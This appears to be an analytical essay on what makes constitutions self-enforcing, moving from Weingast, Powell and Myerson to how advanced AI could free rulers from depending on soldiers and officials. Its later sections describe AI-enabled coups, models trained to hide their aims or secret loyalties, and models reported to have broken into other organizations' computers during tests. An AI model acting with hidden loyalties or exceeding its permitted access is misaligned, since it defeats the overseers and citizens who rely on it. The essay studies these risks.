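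Alberts and colleagues use Chile's return to democracy to show the same logic in reverse. In the 1989 election a center-left coalition won 55 percent of the vote and most of the elected seats in the Senate, but nine senators appointed under Pinochet's constitution gave his allies a majority. Alberts and colleagues think that protections like this helped persuade him to leave power. Chile abolished the appointed seats in 2005, when few people still feared another coup.

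Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, reply to Weingast directly. They agree that no majority should be able to take away basic rights or rig the next election. But they think the side with the most votes should win elections and pass ordinary laws, and they ask exactly where majority rule becomes dangerous. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, each with a single elected chamber and no federal system, are among the world's most stable democracies. In 1952 Norway abolished its so-called Peasant Clause, which had overrepresented rural areas, and in 2009 it abolished its upper chamber, neither of which threatened its democracy.

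Levitsky and Ziblatt point to other things that lower the stakes. Rich people have less to fear from democracy where a conservative party regularly wins elections, where inequality is low, or where they can easily move their money abroad.

This evidence weakens the case for Weingast's remedy more than the case for the limit condition. A Norwegian landowner on the losing side of an election may pay somewhat higher taxes, so little is at stake for him even without a veto. A poor country with huge estates and a political army cannot get the same result by abolishing its senate. The five countries also elect their parliaments by proportional or mixed systems, so a government usually needs the support of several parties, which limits it in another way. Some of the five removed old protections only after the people they protected had stopped being dangerous.

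Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, distinguish protections that can help whichever party is out of power, such as independent courts, from those that favor one side. They argue that a one-sided protection stabilizes democracy only while the favored side could otherwise overthrow democracy by force. Once that danger has passed, the protection gives the favored party an advantage it has not won from voters and a reason to use that advantage to capture other institutions.

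They apply this to the US Senate, where about half the population elects only a fifth of the members. This has been true since the 1790s, but it did not consistently favor one party until rural voters moved toward the Republicans and urban voters toward the Democrats. The resulting advantage also affects the Electoral College and the choice of federal judges, whom the Senate confirms. Chile could remove its appointed senators by amendment, but the US Senate would be much harder to change because the Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote there without its consent.

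A resident of Wyoming has more than 65 times as much representation in the U.S. Senate as a resident of California. People might accept that inequality to avoid a civil war, but it is much harder to defend if the voters it favors would not start one.

### Prediction or hindsight?

Rodriguez and Weingast claim that all successful constitutions satisfy the limit condition. Like the coordination game, this claim can seem to fit any outcome unless researchers have a measure of the stakes taken beforehand. The 1860 census provides such a measure for slavery, so the order in which states seceded is better evidence for the theory than secession itself.

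Scholars can disagree even about whether a constitutional bargain broke. Weingast's manuscript is about the failure of American democracy in the Civil War. In a footnote to their 2010 chapter, Mittal and colleagues describe the war as a crisis between two incompatible ideas of the Union, not as a constitutional failure in itself. If the same war can count as a constitutional failure or not, the theory is too easy to fit to the evidence.

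Elkins and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which is to assume that a civil war ended a constitution because it came just before the end. More than half of constitutions survive wars, coups and similar shocks. The researchers therefore recorded crises whether or not the constitution survived them, and measured features of its design separately. They expected long, detailed constitutions to end sooner, but these lasted slightly longer. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws and, in democracies, where the public had approved the document.

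None of these features directly measures what a powerful group stands to lose. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) observes that political scientists had made claims about elite agreements and the stakes of power without properly examining how the agreements work. Helmke and Paine cite a survey of democracies between 1975 and 2015, in which Benjamin Graham and colleagues found that democracy survived more often where institutions constrained the government. This finding supports Weingast, but governments may also accept constraints more readily where the powerful already have little to fear from one another.

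There is also a bias in the other direction. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, use data going back to 1800 to show that outgoing dictatorships often write protections for their own elites into the constitutions they leave behind. An old elite strong enough to demand such protections may also be strong enough to stage a coup, so democracies with these protections could fail more often than others even if the protections prevented some coups.

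## Can a constitution bind a party that becomes far stronger than the rest?

Pinochet remained head of Chile's army until 1998, so the politicians who replaced him had a good reason to respect the protections he had left behind. If one party to a constitution becomes so strong that nobody else can hurt it, the others can no longer protect themselves this way.

On one view, a party far stronger than the rest can be restrained only by **countervailing force**, the ability of others to defeat or seriously harm it if it breaks the rules. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words."

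The ruler's calculation gives this view some support. A one-in-four chance of defeat is enough to deter a ruler who would gain 10 if he won and lose 30 if he were defeated. If the chance of defeat drops to one in a hundred, the loss would have to be 990 to deter him.

### Half a million militiamen

Opponents of the US Constitution feared that the national government would raise an army and crush the states. In *Federalist No. 46*, Madison estimated that no country could keep a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population, which would give the United States at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. He argued that they would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or about 17 to 20 for every soldier.

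Madison relied on organization as well as numbers. He thought the peoples of Europe might be able to overthrow their rulers if they had weapons, but he was sure they could if they also had local governments of their own choosing and militia officers loyal to those governments. American state governments could warn one another, agree on a plan and command the militia. Thirteen governments could coordinate far more easily than a huge number of individuals.

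He also expected resistance to begin long before any fighting. Citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and state legislatures could obstruct them. A large army would take years to build, and voters would have to keep electing the people who were building it.

Hamilton had cast doubt on the military part of this argument a month earlier. He wrote in *Federalist 25* that only a regular army could successfully fight a regular army, and that relying on the militia had nearly lost Americans their independence.

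Madison's argument also assumes that the people and the states would be on the same side. He concluded that if the federal government depended on the people, it would not plot against them, and if it did not depend on them, it would lack their confidence and the states would defeat it. His reasoning leaves out a government that turns on a minority with most people's support. The militia might then split, or help the government.

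According to an essay on *Federalist No. 46* from the website of the gun-rights advocate David Kopel, Madison was right for about a century and a half that Americans would not accept a large permanent army. The United States now has about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than half of one percent of the population. That is still below Madison's ceiling of one percent, but the number of soldiers is a much weaker measure of military power when one side has jets and satellites.

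The states have also lost much of their control over the militia, because the president can take command of its modern successor, the National Guard. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in army paratroopers to protect the students. Federal force defended constitutional rights in this case, but Madison's comparison of state and federal forces no longer held, because the president could take over the state's soldiers.

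North and Weingast think that if Charles I had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did, he could have put down the first rising, and the English opposition would probably have failed in the 1640s. England's later politics and economy might then have looked more like those of France and Spain. Nobody can test this claim, but if it is right, even the threat of removal that restrained kings after 1688 depended on the Crown's earlier military weakness.

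### When one side is about to grow stronger

Madison compared two forces of a given size. Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) studies what happens when the balance of power between two parties is changing.

Fighting destroys things that the parties could have shared, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to a fight. They may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength. But Powell showed that they may fight even when they know each other's strength exactly, because they cannot commit themselves to future divisions. A party that will soon be stronger can promise to share fairly next year, but by then it will be able to take more. A constitution has the same weakness, because it is largely a promise about how people will use power later.

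In an example constructed for this report, two parties share a prize worth 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its present value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Either party can fight for permanent control, but fighting destroys a fifth of the total, leaving 8 for the winner. One party has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to it.

Suppose the declining party's chance of winning a fight will fall to 10 percent next year. If it waits, it can take at most the whole prize of 1 this year. Next year its rival could get 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 by fighting and will accept nothing less, so the declining party can get at most 2.8, which is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.52, less than fighting now, so the declining party fights. If the rival would concede only the 0.8 that the declining party could get by fighting next year, waiting is worth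 just 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72.

Now suppose the chance will fall only to 45 percent. Even the hardest bargain then leaves the declining party with 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 next year, which is worth 3.24 today. Waiting can therefore yield 4.24, so a bargain is possible.

Powell's general condition is that no peaceful bargain can hold if the amount a party can secure for itself by force will grow by the next period by more than both parties together save by not fighting. In the example, the rival can secure 4 today and 7.2 next year, which is worth 6.48 today. The increase is 2.48, while peace saves only 2.

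Inequality alone never meets this condition. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, and a fight would destroy 2 of them. The weak party has a 10 percent chance of winning, the strong one has 90 percent, and these odds will not change. The weak party can then expect 0.8 from fighting and the strong one 7.2. Both have a reason to settle and avoid the loss, but the weak party will get at most 2.8, because the strong one won't accept less than 7.2. A constitution between very unequal parties can therefore last for a long time while giving the weaker one very little.

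A gradual decline can have the same result. If the declining party's chance of winning a fight falls by five points a year, from 50 percent to 10, each year it can do at least as well by accepting slightly worse terms as by fighting. A slow shift is less dangerous to peace than a sudden one, but it may be more dangerous to the weaker party's rights, because that party never has a good moment to resist.

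Powell found the same logic in several earlier theories. In one by Acemoglu and Robinson, a poor majority holds power during an economic crisis, when the rich could easily stage a coup. The majority would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the rich expect it to break the promise once the crisis and the danger of a coup have passed, so they stage the coup during the crisis. In a theory by Fearon, rebels fight on while the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to break any deal once it recovers.

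Powell thought the direct evidence was strongest for legislatures, where one election can transform a party's power. He cited the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo's study of American states and the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose the veto when they were politically weak than when they expected to stay in control. A party that will soon be out of office has more reason to bind its successors.

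The evidence is thinner for armed conflict. Powell suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, although he admitted that realistic numbers are very hard to find for such a simple model. The secession of the slave states fits only partly, because slaveholders expected to become weaker, but over decades rather than within a year or two.

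### Why an autocrat needs a court

James II's standing army in 1688 was larger than the one William brought from Holland, but it protected him only as long as its officers were willing to fight for him. Several senior officers, including John Churchill, changed sides, and James retreated without fighting a major battle.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, built a theory of government on this kind of dependence. In his theory the ruler's own supporters restrain the ruler, which makes it the main reply to the view that only opposing force can restrain a dominant party.

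In Myerson's model, a ruler collects a country's revenue until a challenger appears. Ordinary people obey whoever they recognize as the ruler, so he needs his captains only when he has to fight. The captains would rather not fight, and they will do it only in return for a share of the revenue afterward, which the ruler will be tempted to keep.

If a ruler deals with each captain separately, a captain he cheats can refuse to fight next time, but the others never find out. Myerson calls such a ruler absolute. Captains have little reason to trust his promises, so he can recruit few of them or none. A court solves this problem by bringing the captains together. Myerson distinguishes a weak court, whose members all abandon a cheating ruler when the next challenger arrives, from a strong one, whose members depose him at once.

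His numerical example shows why the difference matters. Revenue is 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains and an even chance of winning. The captains will fight for 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total, which leaves the ruler 15. With a discount rate of 5 percent, honest rule is worth 100 to him in peacetime. Paying no one and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger defeated him would be worth 360, so a weak court cannot keep him honest. The captains can foresee this, so none of them would fight for him. A strong court reduces the value of cheating to zero, so he pays them.

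The ruler accepts a court that can depose him because he would otherwise never win power. Although he has no equal outside the court, he keeps his promises because his soldiers can talk to one another and leave. Nobody therefore has to match his army.

This restraint can extend to a written constitution. Supporters may take a breach of the constitution as a sign that the leader will cheat them next, especially if he recruited them while promising to obey it. Myerson thinks this works best in old democracies. Supporters of a leader who built his following through bribery or private violence will not be shocked to see more of it.

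Dependence can also spread rights to more people. Myerson notes that states from ancient Greece to modern Europe often extended political rights because they needed the loyalty of larger armies. In England, the common law developed from around 1160 partly because Henry II needed to assure former supporters of both sides in a recent civil war that he would treat them equally.

This kind of protection has serious limits. A court protects its members, who may not care if the ruler robs everyone else. They may even prefer to keep the court small. When Myerson assumes that the captains rule as equals and share the revenue, each side in his example has 18 captains instead of 30, because every new member takes a full share.

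Captains are also less protected when challengers are rare. With even odds in each fight, a ruler with a weak court will reliably pay his captains at most 40 percent of the revenue if he expects a challenger every five years. If he expects one every hundred years, the limit falls to about 8 percent under Myerson's formula. A strong court avoids this problem as long as its members can remove the ruler themselves, because they do not have to wait for an outsider.

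Ivan the Terrible and Stalin prevented this by terrorizing their courtiers and keeping them too suspicious of one another to act together. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions, since nobody would have helped these men to power if they had known what was coming. This is probably true but not very reassuring, because supporters do misjudge leaders, and Stalin stayed in power until he died. After his death, the party elite made its own privileges more secure, which is closer to what the model predicts.

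### When leaving costs too much

Members of a federation can also need one another and still be very unequal. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, describe two dangers and argue that reducing one tends to make the other worse. If the center is too strong, it can overawe the states. If it is too weak, each state leaves the others to pay for common goods such as defense, and the federation falls apart.

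De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005) model this trade-off in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*. The center provides things the states cannot easily provide alone, and it can punish states that do not contribute. What each side gets also depends on how much a state would lose by leaving.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A state receives services worth 10 a year from the federation and could produce 6 by itself. If it can leave freely, the center can take up to 4 a year before the state prefers to leave. If leaving would bring losses equivalent to 3 a year, the center can take up to 7. If the center takes the full 7, the state keeps only 3, half of what it had before it joined, but it stays because leaving would also give it 3.

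An army that helps the center defend the states against foreign enemies can also help it punish states that leave. States might therefore want to create a center somewhat weaker than would be best for defense alone. If the center later grows stronger than they intended, leaving may do them more harm than staying.

De Figueiredo and Weingast also argue that a federal constitution can be a focal point that helps the states resist the center together. This is Weingast's coordination game with states in place of citizens. The center can try to divide the states by favoring some over others.

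Russia has had both a weak central government and a strong one. In the 1990s several regions withheld taxes from Moscow. Vladimir Putin then strengthened the center, and at the end of 2004 he signed a law that ended the direct election of regional governors. Direct elections returned in 2012 with restrictions on who could run. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a center this strong can extract more from the regions until they no longer benefit from taking part in the federal bargain, which then fails even though the country stays together.

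A central government can make defiance expensive by withholding money, without using soldiers. The essay on Kopel's website credits the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which cut off federal education money to segregated schools, with ending the southern states' formal resistance to desegregation. The result was good, but a government could use the same method for worse purposes. In 2012 the Supreme Court limited its use. Congress had threatened to withhold all federal Medicaid money from states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for poor people. The loss could exceed a tenth of a state's budget, and the Court ruled that the threat left the states no real choice.

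### Which inequalities break the bargain?

A party can be much stronger than the others and still be constrained. Louis XIV of France was far more powerful than any of his nobles, but Myerson cites the historian Samuel Finer's judgment that aristocratic rights and courtly privileges constrained him heavily. A king who relies on nobles as officers and administrators has reasons to respect their privileges even if he could defeat each of them separately.

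The gap becomes fatal when the stronger party no longer needs anyone who could safely withdraw their help. Being needed is not enough to protect people. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the labor of enslaved people, but this gave enslaved people very little protection, because anyone who refused to work faced violence and armed patrols made it very hard to organize. A captain in Myerson's strong court can leave, tell the others why, and expect them to act. A captain without these abilities may be just as useful to the ruler but have almost no power over him.

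A rapid shift in strength can destroy a constitution even if the parties start as equals and still need each other. The weaker party may attack while it has a chance, or miss that chance and have to accept whatever the stronger one offers. Promises of good behavior will not solve this, because the stronger party will be able to break them. Limiting the shift may help.

In the example based on Powell's theory, suppose the rising party lets its rival's officers keep command of part of the army, so that the rival's chance of winning falls only to 30 percent instead of 10. Waiting can then be worth up to 4.96 to the rival, more than the 4 it would get by fighting now. Peace can be worth as much as 6 to the rising party, compared with 4 for war, so it has a reason to accept the limit before it becomes dominant. But the limit has to be hard to reverse. If the rising party can dismiss those officers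 next year, its rival still has good reason to fight now.

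## Would advanced AI free rulers from the people they depend on?

The captains in Myerson's court can restrain their ruler only because he cannot fight without them. Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day let a ruler fight without such people. AI systems are computer programs that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing software or studying satellite images, and some can also steer machines such as drones. A **holder of advanced AI** is a person, firm or government that controls the use of the most capable systems. If a holder could give these systems the work of soldiers and officials, those people could no longer stop the holder by refusing to do it.

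Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI might change society. They start by observing that even dictators rely on other people. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this dependence spreads power through society whether or not the constitution does.

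Their evidence about the past is fairly good. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This is an equilibrium, since an officer who expects the rest of the army to refuse would take a great risk by joining a plot.

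Their claims about AI are forecasts about systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and that can do physical work through robots. They wrote in April 2025 that this would take AI far more capable than any available then, although many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI has improved quickly since then, but no army has replaced its soldiers with it.

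Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, since there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a defensible reason to demand that military AI systems follow his orders. A government that fears losing a war may also deploy these systems before testing them properly.

Another difficulty, perhaps the most serious, is specifying what a law-abiding AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. When Bukele ran for a second consecutive term in El Salvador, he had a court ruling in his favor, so a system that followed the law as judges stated it might have helped him.

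### Fewer people to refuse

The number of people needed to carry out an unlawful order affects the chance that someone will refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order needs ten people, each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal defeats it. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If AI that always obeys takes over eight of the ten jobs, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

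The ruler in the opening section's example would gain 10 from success and lose 30 from defeat, so he holds back when the chance of defeat is at least 25 percent. He is deterred if he depends on ten people but not if he depends on two, even though each person is as willing to refuse as before. Three would be just enough, because the chance that at least one of them refuses is 27 percent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one refusal is enough to defeat the order, but a ruler can usually give the job to somebody else. If it took three refusals out of ten, the chance of defeat would be only 7 percent, and even having to rely on ten people would not deter him.

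Whether one person refuses an order also depends on what others do. The soldiers in Seoul could see the crowd, the cameras and one another, and each soldier who hesitated made it safer for the next to hesitate. The opposite can also happen, with everybody obeying because everybody else seems to. Copies of a single AI system could behave even more alike than soldiers do, so if one copy would carry out the order, the others probably would too.

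There is already some evidence that AI lets fewer people do the same work. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that analyzes video with AI, can now do what once required 2,000. Analyzing video is very different from carrying out a coup, and the 20 may be as willing to object as the 2,000 were. But officials who wanted to misuse the results would face far fewer people who might stop them.

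### Hidden loyalties and unequal access

A government could insist on AI systems that obey the law and still end up with systems that appear to serve the institutions that use them while working for someone else. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty. It thinks the person they serve would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, especially if the company had already replaced the employees who might have noticed and objected.

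Researchers have trained AI models to hide an aim until some later occasion. Forethought says that this deception is basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a major system without colleagues noticing would be very difficult with 2025 technology. So people can build deceptive systems, but the claim that someone could build one that careful inspectors would miss is a forecast. Inspection will also improve, but Forethought worries that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

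Unequal access to AI could give a few people an advantage even if every system worked as intended. Forethought accepts that if everybody had the same capabilities, groups could keep one another in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. But AI development is expensive and already concentrated. By April 2025, only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the first company to benefit might pull far ahead of the others.

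Access inside a company could narrow too, sometimes for good reasons. A system that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous in the hands of criminals, so a company may sensibly keep it from the public and from most of its own staff. But this leaves a few executives and officials with a tool that nobody outside can match, which can make people more vulnerable to an attack by those few even as it protects them from criminals.

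### Losing leverage without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that citizens could lose most of their power without anyone overthrowing the government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she pointed out that most people have some leverage because others need their work. If AI could do all that work more cheaply, a general strike would hurt only the strikers.

Taxes would also become a weaker check on rulers. Governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might become less accountable too. William III might have refused Parliament's terms in the 1690s if he had had that kind of income.

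Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish voting. She imagines a country where nobody has a job and candidates compete for votes by promising larger payments from the state, while a small group that controls the AI systems decides foreign policy and shapes what people believe. This scenario depends on AI doing most or all human work, and she says she would not be very concerned about such an extreme outcome if AI stopped improving.

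Work gives people leverage only if they can safely refuse to do it, which enslaved people could not. People who do no paid work can still have influence. Politicians in democracies, for example, pay close attention to retired people because they vote in large numbers. Losing the leverage of labor would therefore matter most in countries where votes had already stopped counting, or where strikes forced rulers to hold honest elections.

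Hadshar also considers the objection that nearly everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including many people who are now rich or influential, so they would have good reason to stop it together. She replies that events may move too fast for them. People may also struggle to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary corruption, or a war or mass unemployment may distract them. The new elite could also buy off much of the old one.

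Weingast's game has much the same problems. One is that the ruler can pay a favored group to stay quiet. Most rulers cannot afford to pay many people, but if AI made those who control it enormously rich, they could pay far more people than any past ruler.

### Winning a race and losing the checks

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, before China does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The program would try to build artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

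In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between countries to build advanced AI could destroy the democracy it is supposed to defend. Those who favor a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over every other country. If so, the few people who controlled the winning system would have a similar advantage over everyone else at home. They might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A race would also push them to work quickly and in secret, which would leave Congress, the courts and the public little chance to decide what limits the system should have. The survival of democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

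Katzke and Futerman adopt their opponents' assumption that superintelligence would give someone a decisive advantage, to show where it leads, without arguing that it is true. They add that if AI made armies stronger only gradually, other countries would probably keep up. Gradual progress would also give legislators, judges and rival companies within a country time to respond. The danger to domestic checks is greatest if the change is sudden, which is also when Powell's theory predicts that bargains break down.

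Overwhelming force against other countries does not always give a leader control at home. An American president can destroy a foreign capital with nuclear weapons but cannot use them to arrest a senator or collect a tax. AI poses a domestic danger because the same systems could fight a war, watch the population and run a government department.

### A president who can supervise everyone

Rozenshtein worries about a less dramatic risk that may be much closer, and his argument does not depend on superintelligence. Later, on the podcast Executive Functions, he described it as a claim about the next three to five years of AI.

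Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, starts from the **unitary executive theory**, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control over everything the executive branch does. Lawyers have argued about the theory for two centuries, but he thinks the real limit on presidents has always been practical. The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and has to leave the rest to officials, who may delay his orders, misread them or never find out what he wants.

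AI could remove much of this difficulty. The government could train a system on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and proposed rule against what he would probably want. The system would estimate his position even on subjects he had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or the labeling of organic food.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to increase what presidents can do with the executive branch once they control it. Law enforcement is one of his examples. Congress has often set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors, who were too few to pursue every case, to overlook minor offenses. If AI could detect every violation, a president could enforce existing laws far more severely than Congress intended, without new legislation.

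Some of this has already begun. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. This is evidence that a government can use AI to watch its own staff, but not that the staff became more obedient. Both uses were also much less advanced than a system that predicts a president's wishes.

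Even if that system worked, the president would still depend on the people who trained it. He could check only a small sample of its decisions, so they could influence thousands of other decisions without his knowledge. He might end up replacing many officials who sometimes ignored him with a few people who could secretly act in his name.

The law has moved partly in the direction Rozenshtein feared. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case over the president's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court appeared to adopt a broad version of the unitary executive theory. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) quotes Jack Goldsmith, a law professor sympathetic to the theory, saying that a broad reading of the decision "supercharges presidential power."

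But Rozenshtein's lecture also used Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of powers that courts usually leave alone, and the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down four months later. Judges can rule against an automated department as easily as a human one. The harder problem is that an automated department may have nobody inside who would make it obey the ruling.

Rozenshtein supports using AI in government, where he thinks it could make services faster and less biased. But he argues that delay and dissent among officials, which presidents regard as a fault, also help to prevent tyranny. Officials protect the constitution when they stall unlawful orders, but they can also stall lawful policies that voters chose. The same officials tend to do both, so a president who automated the jobs of those who stall lawful policies would usually also remove the people who would stall unlawful orders.

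O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, predict that AI will "come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a later one. How much federal work AI will take over, and how soon, is uncertain.

### Could an AI system refuse?

Machines that replace soldiers and officials need not obey every order. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic set out in January 2026 how it wants its model, Claude, to behave, makes much the same historical argument as Forethought. People who wanted to take power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and AI could make them unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

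The document absolutely forbids Claude to assist an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to use judgment, considering whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

A system like this could make a constitution safer if it were less likely to obey unlawful orders than the people it replaced. In the earlier illustration, suppose the AI doing eight of the ten jobs refuses unlawful orders 90 percent of the time, with all its copies deciding alike. Together with the two remaining people, it would defeat the order 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for ten people.

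But the document is evidence only of what one company intends, not of what its models would do in a coup. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. It also says that the document covers the models it offers for general use, and that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

The absolute rules limit Claude's own actions without directing it to stop other people. Claude would be like a soldier who refuses to march on parliament but has no orders to defend it.

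The company also writes the rules meant to restrain it, and can change them. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" for this reason. A constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and the article argues that Anthropic's document does not set out to do that. A rule that a company can remove by retraining its model is a parchment barrier unless someone else has the means and motive to defend it. A ruler could also buy from a different company whose systems obey more readily.

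Other critics doubt that refusal is the right model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, observes that Claude's constitution treats Claude as a conscientious objector, a status people normally reserve for those with genuine moral commitments. A government also needs its lawful orders carried out if it is to protect people, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticizes Anthropic for stressing the dangers of centralized power while largely dismissing those of a state too weak to act.

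### What the holders still need

Whoever controls advanced AI today depends on many other people. Rozenshtein cites a projection by the research organization Epoch AI that the computing clusters used to train leading models will cost more than $100 billion by 2030. Few people could pay for one without investors or a legislature. The chips come through a long supply chain, and a few firms in it are very hard to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The data centers also need a lot of electricity.

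Katzke and Futerman think a large AI project would be difficult to hide, because outsiders could notice its energy use, construction sites and purchases. That would give others time to act before the project succeeded.

But these suppliers protect the public only if they can withdraw their help in time. A chipmaker that stops deliveries slows a holder's growth but leaves it with the chips it already has. An electricity company could shut down a data center much faster, if its workers were willing and the data center had no power supply of its own. A government could order both companies to keep supplying the holder.

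Employees also have some power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But they could not stop the project itself, because the Defense Department was able to continue it with other contractors.

Several American and Chinese companies have powerful AI systems in 2026, so none can assume that its rivals will be defenseless. This competition is a reason to doubt that one company could quickly overpower everyone else. It offers less protection against a government, which can make demands of every AI company in its territory. China's advanced AI would do little to protect Americans from a president who used American AI against them.

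AI could also help citizens and legislatures notice violations. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have systems as good as the executive's. A system that compared every payment with the law authorizing it could find illegally withheld money in days and explain the violation in terms voters of both parties understood. In Weingast's game, this would help people agree that a transgression had occurred.

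But it would not give them a reason to resist. In 2025 Congress's own auditors found that the administration was illegally withholding money, and the majority in Congress did little about it.

Finally, a ruler cannot be sure that AI systems will obey him. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. This evidence from existing systems weakens the assumption that AI will do exactly what a ruler wants.

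Such behavior might deter a cautious plotter, who would have to stake his life on systems that sometimes do things nobody ordered. But it is a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, because a model that breaks into a company's computers during a test has ignored its limits without defending anybody's rights. Forethought points out that systems that only appeared loyal could help a coup succeed and might then take power from the person who had used them.

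## Which checks on the holders of advanced AI could enforce themselves?

People have proposed better safeguards than unreliable AI, from outside auditors to AI that refuses unlawful orders. To judge a safeguard, it helps to ask who can see a violation, who can stop it, why they would want to, and whether their power would survive if the AI's holder grew stronger. A check that fails on any of these can fail altogether, as a company board found in 2023.

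### The board that dismissed its chief executive

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

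Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board gave in within five days. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss him. A law firm later found that it had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. But the board could not run the company without the staff he led, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many of them also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

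The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees who might have supported them could not tell what Altman had done wrong, so they had no shared reason to think he had broken a rule.

The employees turned out to be the strongest check in the company. Like the captains in Myerson's strong court, they could talk to one another and leave together. They used this power to protect their leader, but they could use it against him another time. They will keep it only while OpenAI needs their work, which AI may eventually do instead.

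### A promise that its maker could rewrite

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

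Anthropic published this change, so anyone could see it, but nobody outside the company could prevent it. Like a king who had promised to repay a war loan, the company was most likely to break its promise when keeping it became burdensome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 6 in trust by breaking its pledge to pause. By pausing, it would lose 2 if its rivals also paused and 12 if they continued. The company will keep the pledge only if it expects its rivals to pause. Fiercer competition might raise the 12 to 20 without changing the 6, which would make an unconditional pledge less believable.

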